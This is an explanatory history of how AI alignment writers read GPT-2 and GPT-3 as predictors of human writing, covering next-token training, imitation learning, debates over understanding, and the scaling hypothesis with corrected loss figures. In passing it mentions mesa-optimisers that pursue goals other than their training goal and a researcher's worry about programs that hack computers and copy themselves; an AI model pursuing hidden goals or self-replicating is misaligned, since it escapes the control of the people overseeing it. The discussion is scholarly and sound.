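# How the AI alignment community read GPT-2 and GPT-3 as models of human writing

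## What were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who was reading them?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both were trained only to predict how a passage of human writing continues, but they could also do tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for, such as answering questions about a document.

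Some of the closest readers of GPT-2 and GPT-3 worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, or wrote about it on blogs and forums. They had worried for years about machines more capable than humans, and most of them pictured these machines as pursuing goals. GPT-2 continued text, and through 2019 and 2020 they argued about whether it was an early form of what they worried about or something else, perhaps something safer.

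GPT-2 and the GPT-3 of May 2020 had only the first of the three stages of training that current models like ChatGPT go through. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, describes these stages (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In the first, pretraining, a model learns only to predict a large body of text. It is then trained on instructions paired with good responses, and finally on people's preferences between answers. A model with only pretraining might answer a question, or might add four more, since people also write lists of questions.

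### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". From these five words, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Their example uses a vocabulary of only four words, with scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". To turn the scores into probabilities, the model raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. "All" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

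The model then receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Here that word is "all", so the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the text had continued with "that", the penalty would have been about 2.5. The penalty is zero when the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The loss is the average of these penalties over many tokens, and lower is better.

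The network's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside it. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. In the example, this pushes the score for "all" up in proportion to the 0.56 by which its probability falls short of 1, and pushes the score for each other word down in proportion to that word's probability. If the probability of "all" rises to 0.50, the penalty drops to 0.69. Training then moves on to the next position with the true text, "So long and thanks for all", regardless of what the model predicted. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next word at each position.

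The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The penalties for the tokens therefore add up to minus the logarithm of the passage's probability. The model with the lowest possible loss would be the one whose probabilities match those of the human text, and in that sense GPT-2 is a model of human writing.

Counting phrases is not enough to predict text well. Stephen Wolfram calculates in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that 40,000 common English words make some 60 trillion possible three-word sequences, while a crawl of the web might hold a few hundred billion words. Most longer sequences have never occurred, so the network has to generalise from the ones that have. Much of the later disagreement was about whether this generalisation reflected a grasp of the subject or great skill at imitating phrasing.

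After training, the same model can generate text. A user supplies a prompt, which is a text for the model to continue. The program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, recomputes the probabilities, and draws again. After "So long and thanks for" it would pick "all" 44 times in 100. Always taking the most likely token produces flat text that soon repeats itself, as Wolfram shows with GPT-2, while drawing from the unadjusted probabilities lets in too many odd words. Users therefore tend to shift probability toward the likelier tokens. One common setting, a "temperature" of 0.5, raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

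Early readers mostly judged these models by samples. Each sample was one of a huge number of possible outputs, generated under settings someone had chosen, and often someone had chosen the sample too. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of GPT-2, acknowledged that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable samples about half the time.

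### The two models

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers in the network | 48 | 96 |
| Longest text it can take into account | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training text | about 8 million web pages (40 GB) | 300 billion tokens, mainly filtered web pages |
| Release | full weights, in four steps over nine months | access over the internet, weights withheld |

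In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted to train GPT-2 on text that some human had thought worth reading, so they collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. They speculated that a big enough model would learn tasks from such text without being taught them, because the text contains people performing those tasks. For instance, they found English sentences that included a French phrase and its translation. Learning some French would help a model predict the second half of such a sentence.

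The results gave this some support. Without further training, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. On a reading-comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on the test's 127,000-plus examples. It still fell well short of specialised systems on most practical tasks. The researchers also noted that even their largest model underfit its training text, which left room for a larger model to do better.

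OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model. It said it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing, and did not mention the risk of a model with aims of its own. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. (It had originally put the three smaller ones at 117, 345 and 762 million.) It spaced out the releases to give outsiders time to study each size before the next arrived. With the last release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not see every threat.

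GPT-3 was largely a bigger version of GPT-2, with more than a hundred times as many parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's architecture except for one change to attention, the mechanism by which the network relates each token to earlier ones. Some layers now used only part of the preceding text. They also broadened the training data to a filtered crawl of the web, two collections of books, English Wikipedia and an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked pages.

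Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years of work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second. This figure is based on roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Because the design had barely changed since GPT-2, GPT-3 was close to an experiment on size, and Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions to see what changed as the models got larger.

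OpenAI released the paper without a blog post or media campaign, as Gwern Branwen noted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on what the results implied for general intelligence. Interest widened after OpenAI let selected users try the model over the internet that summer.

### Few-shot learning

Few-shot learning, which the title of the GPT-3 paper refers to, was what struck many readers most. It means doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. One of the paper's prompts begins with a solved case: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", then a blank, an arrow, and the answer "Bob". The prompt ends with an unsolved case, "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a", followed by a blank and an arrow. The most likely continuation is a single word that fills the blank.

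The puzzles come from a test called LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. A plain language model has no information that the next word must be the last, so it spreads its probability over every sensible continuation of the sentence, which lowers its score. Solved examples in the prompt show the format. With them, GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% with no examples (the zero-shot setting). With one example it got only 72.5%, perhaps because one is too few to establish a pattern. Elsewhere in the paper, prompts typically contain between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit.

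"Learning" may be too strong a word here. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and suspected the answer varies by task. Alignment writers soon disagreed about this.

### Prediction as imitation

Imitation learning means training a system to act as a demonstrator acted, rather than to maximise a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system is trained on records of what an expert did in different situations until it gives the expert's actions high probability. Engineers have taught cars to steer this way from recordings of human drivers. The procedure described above is behaviour cloning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the page. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states this equivalence mathematically, and *Computational-Statistical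 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

Text models and cloned drivers share a characteristic fault, which is that their errors can compound. A car that drifts slightly off its line meets views that were never in the recordings, steers worse, and drifts further. A language model that is generating text conditions on its own earlier words, which it never did in training, so one mistake can lead to more. Some researchers have considered this a basic limit of the method. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* points instead to more ordinary causes, such as the network's design, the data and the optimisation.

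In the 2019 GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues described ordinary machine learning as training a system to "imitate" correct behaviour, and said that the web contains "naturally occurring demonstrations" of tasks. These terms could have suggested a comparison with imitation learning, but they classed their own method as unsupervised learning, as language researchers usually did, and presented it as a way of estimating the distribution of text.

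Alignment researchers had their own reasons for overlooking imitation. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which had introduced many people to the subject, focused on machines that relentlessly pursue a badly chosen final goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a widely read research agenda from 2016, used the running example of a cleaning robot that might game its reward or break things while pursuing it. The most celebrated systems of those years, such as the Go program AlphaGo, owed much of their strength to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. All of these examples were agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome, though what else the word requires is disputed. GPT-2's pretraining gave it no outcome to bring about, because the training text already existed and the model's guesses could not change the words that came next.

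The label still fits only loosely. A driving system copies one driver or a few, whereas GPT-3 was trained on text by millions of writers who disagreed with each other, and only on their words, not on what they were looking at or hoping to achieve. The loss also weights every token equally, which Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation. Giving the correct drug dose a low probability adds no more to the loss than giving a correct comma the same low probability. And "imitation" describes what training rewards, which leaves open how the resulting network works.

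*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which appeared four months after GPT-2, gave the field a vocabulary for that last worry. It distinguishes a system that training has optimised from a system that itself optimises. An inner optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser, is a process inside a trained model that searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal the model was trained on.

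Older ideas also turned out to fit text models. People had long debated whether an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and does not act in the world, would be safe. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised scheme proposed by the researcher Paul Christiano, a human answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Nobody can build HCH as stated, but a machine that predicts well what a given person would write looks like a possible component. This is partly why proposals to imitate humans found a new audience after GPT-2.

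### The readers

Most of the discussion took place in public, on a few websites. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, lets anyone register and post. On the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, only members post, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, was read far beyond AI until Alexander took it offline in June 2020, a few weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer who runs gwern.net, had trained GPT-2 further on poetry before writing about GPT-3. Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, kept a blog on Tumblr and ran a GPT-2 bot there that answered readers in imitation of the blog's style.

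Other readers worked at OpenAI, which employed safety researchers, and some had helped make GPT-3. Brown and colleagues thank two safety researchers who worked there in 2019, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, for early discussions of scaling up language models. Dario Amodei designed and led the GPT-3 research, and he and Christiano had both co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The readers also included students and hobbyists. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, announced a plan to publish a home-made replica of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues report that Leahy dropped the plan after talking to researchers. A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build open models of the same kind.

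"The alignment community" is shorthand for all of these people, who held no common view. Branwen and the LessWrong writer bmk thought GPT-3 showed that simple networks keep getting more intelligent as they grow. In 2021 nostalgebraist, who had used GPT-2 heavily, answered both in *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicting that bigger successors would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not.

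## What did alignment writers conclude from GPT-2 in 2019?

The argument over GPT-2 began within days of OpenAI's announcement and at first concerned a handful of sample texts. In the best known, a two-sentence prompt describes a scientist finding English-speaking unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued it as a science news story, with quotes from a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI noted that this sample took ten tries. Other samples included a homework essay on the US Civil War, a battle scene with Tolkien's characters and a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy. Two writers went through these texts that February and drew different conclusions about what the model had in common with people.

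### The dreaming brain

Scott Alexander posted *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* on Slate Star Codex on 18 February 2019. He was most interested in a battle scene that GPT-2 wrote from a one-sentence prompt in which Legolas and Gimli advance on some orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and the Ring, let the good side win, and gave the victors solemn speeches. But the details were inconsistent, with characters appearing and vanishing, the scene jumping to Rivendell, and sometimes two Rings. Alexander thought this read like a dream, and he meant the comparison literally, writing that GPT-2 "works the same way as the dreaming brain".

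Alexander's argument starts from a theory in neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next. Doing this well requires a model of the world. Someone who hears chirping and has the concept "bird" can predict that there is a winged animal nearby, and that the noise may stop if they shoot an arrow at it. People predict language too, and fill in the end of "get a bite to" before they notice the gap. GPT-2 had learned to do the same with text alone, and Alexander thought that modelling language necessarily means modelling the world. A program might start by learning that pages about the Civil War often contain the word "Confederate". Alexander wrote that after eight million web pages, this had grown into a rudimentary understanding of the war.

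Alexander took from the researchers Hobson, Hong and Friston the idea that the senses correct the brain's predictions while we are awake but not while we dream. GPT-2's predictions also run uncorrected once the prompt ends. Alexander admitted that he didn't understand the researchers' explanation of why dreams are so strange, and suggested that perhaps a weak predictor simply produces muddled characters and sudden changes of scene. He speculated that a sleeping brain might run at 5% of capacity, which might make it about as good as the best AI of 2019.

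A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander, objecting that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that produced a slurry of the internet. In his second post, *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which the SSC Podcast (2019) released as an episode on 21 February, Alexander replied that people are pattern matchers too. He imagined a series of plagiarists. The laziest copies "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell" word for word. A more careful one changes some words, and the next changes the sentence structure. The most careful understands the idea well enough to put it entirely in their own words, which nobody calls plagiarism. Alexander thought GPT-2 had distilled many battle scenes into the concept of a battle scene and then built a new one from it, as a person would, though less well.

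The claim in the title also drew on skills that nobody had trained GPT-2 for. OpenAI got it to summarize an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end. If prediction alone produced these skills, better prediction might produce more of them. *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019), a blog post from that March, sums up the thesis that all of intelligence is predictive modelling, so general intelligence is in some sense a linear extrapolation of what GPT-2 does.

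The argument is weakest where it infers that brains and networks work the same way because they share a task. Alexander allowed that prediction isn't all the brain does, and even where a brain and a network both predict, they may do it by different means. Reading a sample also can't establish whether the model copied phrases or worked from a concept, because a battle scene assembled either way can look much the same. But the argument did imply that if the muddles come from weak prediction rather than a missing faculty, they should fade as models get better at predicting.

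The Civil War essay rambles and corrects itself. One of Alexander's readers, Nancy Lebovitz, commented that it seemed to come from a model trained on high school students trying to reach a word count. Another, max, pointed out that the prompt began "For today's homework assignment" and that GPT-2 was evidently responding to those words. Some of the essay's flaws may therefore have been accurate predictions, because a model of human writing predicts what the likely author would write, and the likely author of a homework assignment is a student.

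### Writing and reading on autopilot

Later that February, in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin found that GPT-2's samples looked completely normal when skimmed but stopped making sense when read with attention.

In the unicorn story, the scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn. Ovid was a Roman poet and has nothing to do with horns. The next sentence calls the unicorns "four-horned". The story later suggests that unicorns first arose when a human and a unicorn met, which requires a unicorn to exist already. In the Tolkien scene, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In the Kennedy sample, scientists reconstruct the president's brain using tissue from the upper chest. The sample also gives the size of a human brain as about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of its real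 size.

Constantin also picked out a passage in which GPT-2 described itself. GPT-2 wrote that the project was a first step toward large language systems "without task-specific training data", then added, "That is, we are developing a machine language system" with no explicit rules for producing text. Despite the "That is", the second sentence doesn't restate the first, since a system can do without task-specific training data and still have explicit rules. Alexander had ended the first post with the same passage, calling it a boring sentiment except for its source, and hadn't mentioned the flaw.

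Constantin concluded from this that OpenAI had built something able to "pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their words. Constantin thought people also write and talk on autopilot, and quoted the economist Robin Hanson on student essays. According to Hanson, the median student learns which words tend to go together, and usually gets the answer wrong when an exam question is designed so that those associations mislead. Constantin added that job applicants had all seemed bright in conversation, though most couldn't solve a simple maths problem. Several commenters replied that they could tell such people apart quite easily, and Constantin conceded having probably overestimated how common the experience was.

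A LessWrong commenter offered a more charitable explanation. Readers often miss a repeated "the" because they correct it without noticing, and they may also correct a half-contradictory passage to the nearest meaning that makes sense. If so, skimmers supply the coherence themselves, and the samples are good evidence about what people accept when they aren't concentrating but much weaker evidence about how they write. Constantin's argument about writing depends mostly on Hanson's students.

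Alexander and Constantin both thought GPT-2 did some of what people do, but they disagreed about the rest. Alexander thought it was the same process carried out better. Constantin suspected it was different in kind, and that machine learning could handle effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. The newsletter Last Week in AI reprinted Constantin's essay in September 2019, after OpenAI had released larger versions of GPT-2, with a note that it applied equally to them. Constantin's account was a fair description of 2019's models, but it has dated because later language models work through long problems in explicit steps.

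### Fake news, and very little about alignment

Constantin found the prospect of such text "scary" because anyone would be able to use it to fool readers or manipulate social movements cheaply. As a defence, Constantin suggested that readers "default to null", which means carrying on as if they had never read a passage they can't follow. Readers usually assume that such a passage is true and that they have missed something.

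In a comment on Alexander's first post, Michael Arc had proposed automating this work by using a system like GPT-2 to flag documents that it might have written itself. Another commenter, youzicha, objected that the program draws its samples from the model's own probabilities, so the model could not distinguish them from human writing, and detecting them would take a better model.

On the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell of its policy staff recorded an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which came out that March as *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage was impressed that the model wrote coherent samples and did so at a superhuman rate and scale. Other labs had kept models to themselves before, but Brundage said OpenAI was doing something new by withholding one because of possible misuse and saying so publicly, in the hope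 of making this a norm. Clark compared OpenAI to a lawn mower company that leads its publicity with the news that its mower leaks a little oil.

The link to alignment was indirect. Brundage called the distinction between short-term and long-term AI risks "super overblown", because both raise questions about what to publish and what governments should do, and may involve the same organisations. On that view, holding back GPT-2 was partly practice for later models that might be more dangerous. But the danger they discussed that day was still misuse.

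The blog post *GPT-2: what does it mean?* argued that even that was no cause for worry, because people would decide what to do with the text. It described the model as a "prosthesis" for whatever they wanted to communicate, whether lies or truth. It also argued that a program would have to be a social actor with interests to intervene in human affairs through writing, and found nothing in GPT-2's design that would make it one. On LessWrong, *Implications of GPT-2* raised the possibility that a later version could imitate alignment researchers and so help solve the alignment problem.

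Clark looked back on the misuse forecasts in an essay, which Willison discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark argued that someone can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's reinforcement learning group, talked more about capabilities later in 2019 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu and Corey Washington. Schulman had not worked on GPT-2 and was surprised that it worked so well. He said that a network that predicts every word probably wastes some of its capacity on details that don't matter, but that a big enough network can learn the useful information along with the useless. He said the result had "increased our love of scaling things up" at OpenAI.

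Schulman's view of reasoning was closer to Alexander's than to Constantin's. Reasoning takes more steps of computation than recognising a pattern and is harder for networks to learn, but Schulman saw no strict line between them. He couldn't see, however, how to reproduce people's ability to learn from a single accident. Someone whose glass falls off the edge of a table can learn from it by working out what would have happened if they had put the glass somewhere else.

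The conversation did turn to the dangers of AI, but GPT-2 didn't prompt this. Schulman was more worried about programs that could hack into computers and copy themselves than about physical robots, and most worried about what human life would mean once machines were smarter than people. Nobody on the programme asked whether a text predictor might develop its own aims.

### What linguists could learn from it

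Washington had studied linguistics at MIT in the mid-1980s. Asked whether he would have bet against OpenAI's method beforehand, he said he'd have answered "no way in hell". At the end of 2019, nostalgebraist, the blogger with the GPT-2 bot, asked in an essay why more linguists and psychologists weren't reacting like this.

The essay was aimed at Steven Pinker and especially at Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind GPT-2. Marcus had written that September that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the way a sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts. But in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he had argued that some neural networks manipulate symbols according to rules even when their makers never intended it, and that what mattered was whether a network did this, regardless of whether it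 appeared to.

nostalgebraist then used the older argument against its author. GPT-2 gets verb agreement and irregular forms right, writes long sentences that hold together, and can pick up a style. After some further training on Vladimir Nabokov's novels, it produced passages that nostalgebraist thought would have been good coming from Nabokov. nostalgebraist saw two possibilities, either of which would be a discovery about language. Writing like this may require compositionality, in which case GPT-2 has it somewhere inside, or it may not, in which case far more of language can be done without compositionality than linguists had supposed.

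The essay grants that GPT-2 has no common sense and doesn't know that words refer to things. It calls this the most interesting part, because it means that something can write well without knowing anything. Alexander had said nearly the opposite ten months earlier. GPT-2 might also be unable to do some things that small children can. In the "wug test", an experimenter shows a child an invented creature called a wug, then two of them, and sees whether the child says "wugs". When nostalgebraist tried this test on GPT-2, the results were inconclusive.

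One commenter replied that compositionality is about how words relate to what they mean, and that the kind of writing GPT-2 does mostly doesn't need it. They cited a sample in which a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that this was technically right, but said that no program that deals only in words could show compositionality, whatever its design, so its absence isn't an argument against deep learning in particular. Another commenter thought linguists had little to learn because most of them already assumed that the lower levels of speech work by association, but Washington remembered the field differently.

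About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed the essay and reconsidered its suggestion that GPT-2's network design, the transformer, was specially suited to language. Two OpenAI papers from 2020 had made this much less likely. They suggested that an older design might do about as well with enough data and computing power, and that transformers behave similarly on images, video and mathematics. In the review, nostalgebraist also admitted overstating how far events had supported Marcus's 2001 view that researchers should build knowledge of language into their networks. Nobody had built such knowledge into GPT-2. Neither correction affects the main argument, which depends on what GPT-2 wrote and not on why the design worked.

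### Did GPT-2 understand anything?

Around New Year 2020, a LessWrong post took up the question that nostalgebraist had set aside. Its writer proposed judging GPT-2 as a teacher judges a pupil, by whether it can define an idea, use it in a sentence, summarise it and answer questions about it. In one prompt, Indiana Jones ducked to avoid being "decapitated", and GPT-2 had to define the word. Most of its ten continuations involved cutting something off or killing, and one mentioned a head. The writer took this to mean that GPT-2 had the concept roughly right but was missing an important piece.

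Other results were worse. A model that understood air conditioners should assign a higher probability to "People need to use their air conditioner on a hot day" than to the same sentence with "don't need". GPT-2 did worse than chance on pairs like this. It seemed to have learned that polar bears, "found in" and the Arctic go together, without reliably distinguishing "found" from "not found". Depending on the prompt, it also treated either Barack Obama or Donald Trump as the current president.

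The writer counted this last habit as a failure to keep beliefs consistent, as it would be in a person. But the web pages OpenAI trained GPT-2 on were written over several years by many authors, some under one president and some under the other, so a model that matches their writing should give both presidents' names. Training rewarded GPT-2 for predicting what each author wrote and not for holding one view of its own.

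In the comments, one reader wanted to use "understand" only for systems that can reason with what they know. Their example was a GPT-2 sentence that supports recycling because it doesn't help the environment, then continues "and that's why we are against recycling". Another sceptic said that GPT-2 had beliefs of a sort but no grasp of why it held them. After a few exchanges, the writer and this sceptic agreed that they had much the same picture of what GPT-2 could do but were using "understand" differently.

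Marcus criticized GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020). He praised its fluency, then tested it on simple problems. When told that there were four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 gave the total as 24 cookies. When told that one trophy was added to two others, it gave the total as five. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told *The New Yorker* that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, that would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus called this fundamentally misguided, because people understand many sentences they could never have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of someone to a summer's day.

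That is true, but it shows only that understanding doesn't require prediction. Sutskever had claimed the reverse, that perfect prediction requires understanding. The cookie example doesn't contradict him, because a person who wrote that sentence about the plates would very probably have continued with "four", so 24 was also a bad prediction.

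## Why would better text prediction lead to general intelligence?

Sutskever's claim was about a machine that predicts the next word perfectly, which nobody can build. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen tried to extend the claim to machines that people could build. The essay began as the GPT-3 section of a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and Branwen kept adding to it that year. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if they are large enough and train on enough data with enough computing power.

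### The errors that are left

Branwen calls the first part of the argument the pretraining thesis. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Human writing carries traces of the logic, causes and motives behind it.
2. A model that learns to predict this writing picks up the easy patterns first, starting with letters and moving on to words and grammar.
3. Only understanding can remove the errors that remain after that.
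4. A model with a low enough loss must therefore be intelligent.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the learning process in bits per character. A model's loss on a character is one bit if it gave the correct character a probability of a half, two bits if it gave it a quarter, and so on.

| Loss in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so it guesses evenly among 256 possible characters |
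| about 5 | Some letters are more common than others, and a space comes every five characters or so |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work |
| under 3 | Which words turn up near each other, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| about 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough for a few sentences to sound human |
| about 0.7 | Whatever people know, since this is Branwen's figure for human performance |

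Branwen says these numbers are only illustrative. They come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

The later steps are small because the errors are rare. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Picking "he" or "she" at random adds one bit of loss on that word. The sentence is about 73 characters long, so always getting the pronoun right lowers the loss by about 0.014 bits per character (Branwen says under 0.02). Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but it barely affects the loss. Calling a character dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character by Branwen's estimate.

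Branwen concludes that the last bits of prediction error are the most valuable to eliminate. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it. People differ mainly in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices, where one mistake can put someone in jail. Similarly, a model that predicts slightly better on average may have improved a lot on the rare cases that matter most.

A network could also lower its loss by memorising, and Branwen thinks networks do this whenever it works well enough. A network can store thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need. But the web contains too many sums to store, so with enough data the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them, and the network may switch to it abruptly. Branwen suspected that few-shot learning arose in a similar way, and that GPT-2 had been too small for it or hadn't trained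 for long enough.

Still, some of the remaining errors are impossible to remove, because a reader can't work out the next number in a phone book however much they understand. A model can remove others just by learning more facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor. The thesis therefore depends on how far a model can lower its loss by absorbing facts before it has to learn to reason.

### The scaling formula

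The pretraining thesis leaves open whether anyone can reach a low enough loss, and for that Branwen relied on measurements by OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased the parameters, the data or the computation. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Whether a network was deep or wide made little difference.

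Brown and colleagues extended the curve for computation by another factor of 100 with GPT-3 and its smaller versions, and saw only slight departures from it. Their formula is

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. With 1,000 times as much computation, C is 3.64 million, the power comes to 0.484, and the loss is 1.24.

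The returns diminish steeply. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 10%, so halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much computation. But the curve was predictable, and Branwen had expected it to flatten before models reached GPT-3's size.

### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. Branwen asks what another 30% drop would bring if a 50% drop brought so many new abilities.

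The two figures appear to be in different units. Branwen derived 3.3 bits per token by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and a perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. GPT-3's formula seems to use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Kaplan and colleagues state that their losses are in nats, and their formula gives 1.76 for the computation used to train GPT-3, almost the same as the 1.73 from Brown and colleagues.

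The table puts all three models in the same units. The last row uses Kaplan and colleagues' count of 4.3 characters per token in this kind of text.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 10 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Nats per token | 2.30 | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| Bits per token | 3.32 | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Bits per character | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

On these figures the loss fell by about a quarter, but the comparison is approximate because the test texts differed. GPT-2's figure comes from pages linked on Reddit, while GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered web crawl and 22% Reddit-linked pages.

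OpenAI also tested both models on some of the same texts. On the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of older English text, Radford and colleagues reported a perplexity of 35.8 for GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues reported 20.5 for GPT-3. The loss fell by only 16%. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last words are hard to guess without reading the whole passage, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, so the loss did fall by half. (GPT-3's training data included some LAMBADA passages, but Brown and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference.) These results support Branwen better than the original claim did, since GPT-3 improved much more where prediction depends on following a passage.

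The correction also makes the next predicted improvement about as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, rather than little more than half as big. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a drop of about 25%, and the formula predicts a further drop of 28% from 1,000 times the computation. If the last step brought surprising new abilities, the next one might too, but the formula doesn't predict which ones. Branwen didn't know either, and knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers what GPT-3 would be able to do.

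Kaplan and colleagues had similarly suggested that the smooth fall in loss in their own results might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared it to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it.

### How far the curve can go

The formula also can't hold forever. With unlimited computation it would bring the loss down to zero, and text is never completely predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual modern form as

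loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a description of a particular range of experiments rather than a universal law, because the slope can differ from one range to another.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own curves would break down. In their most efficient way of training, the amount of data grew slowly as computation increased, so the loss predicted from computation eventually fell below the lowest loss predicted to be possible with that much data. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, though they thought the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and 1.73 nats, was already close. Branwen's projection of 1.24 is far beyond that point.

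They also speculated that 1.7 nats might be roughly the floor, where a model has learned everything that text can reliably teach it. In that case, GPT-3's successors would have had little left to learn from text. But they pointed out that near a floor, the distance above it matters more than the total loss, and even a small reduction in that distance could mean a large gain in ability. This resembles Branwen's idea that the last bits are the most valuable. It also means that nobody can tell from the total loss how much a model still has to learn without knowing where the floor is.

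### People are worse at prediction than small models

Branwen used human performance as the target, and asked how anyone could say that a model didn't truly understand if its loss fell below 0.7 bits per character and it could predict the next character of every text as well as a person could. But the table above puts GPT-3 at 0.58, so if the conversion is right, GPT-3 was already below 0.7 when Branwen set that target.

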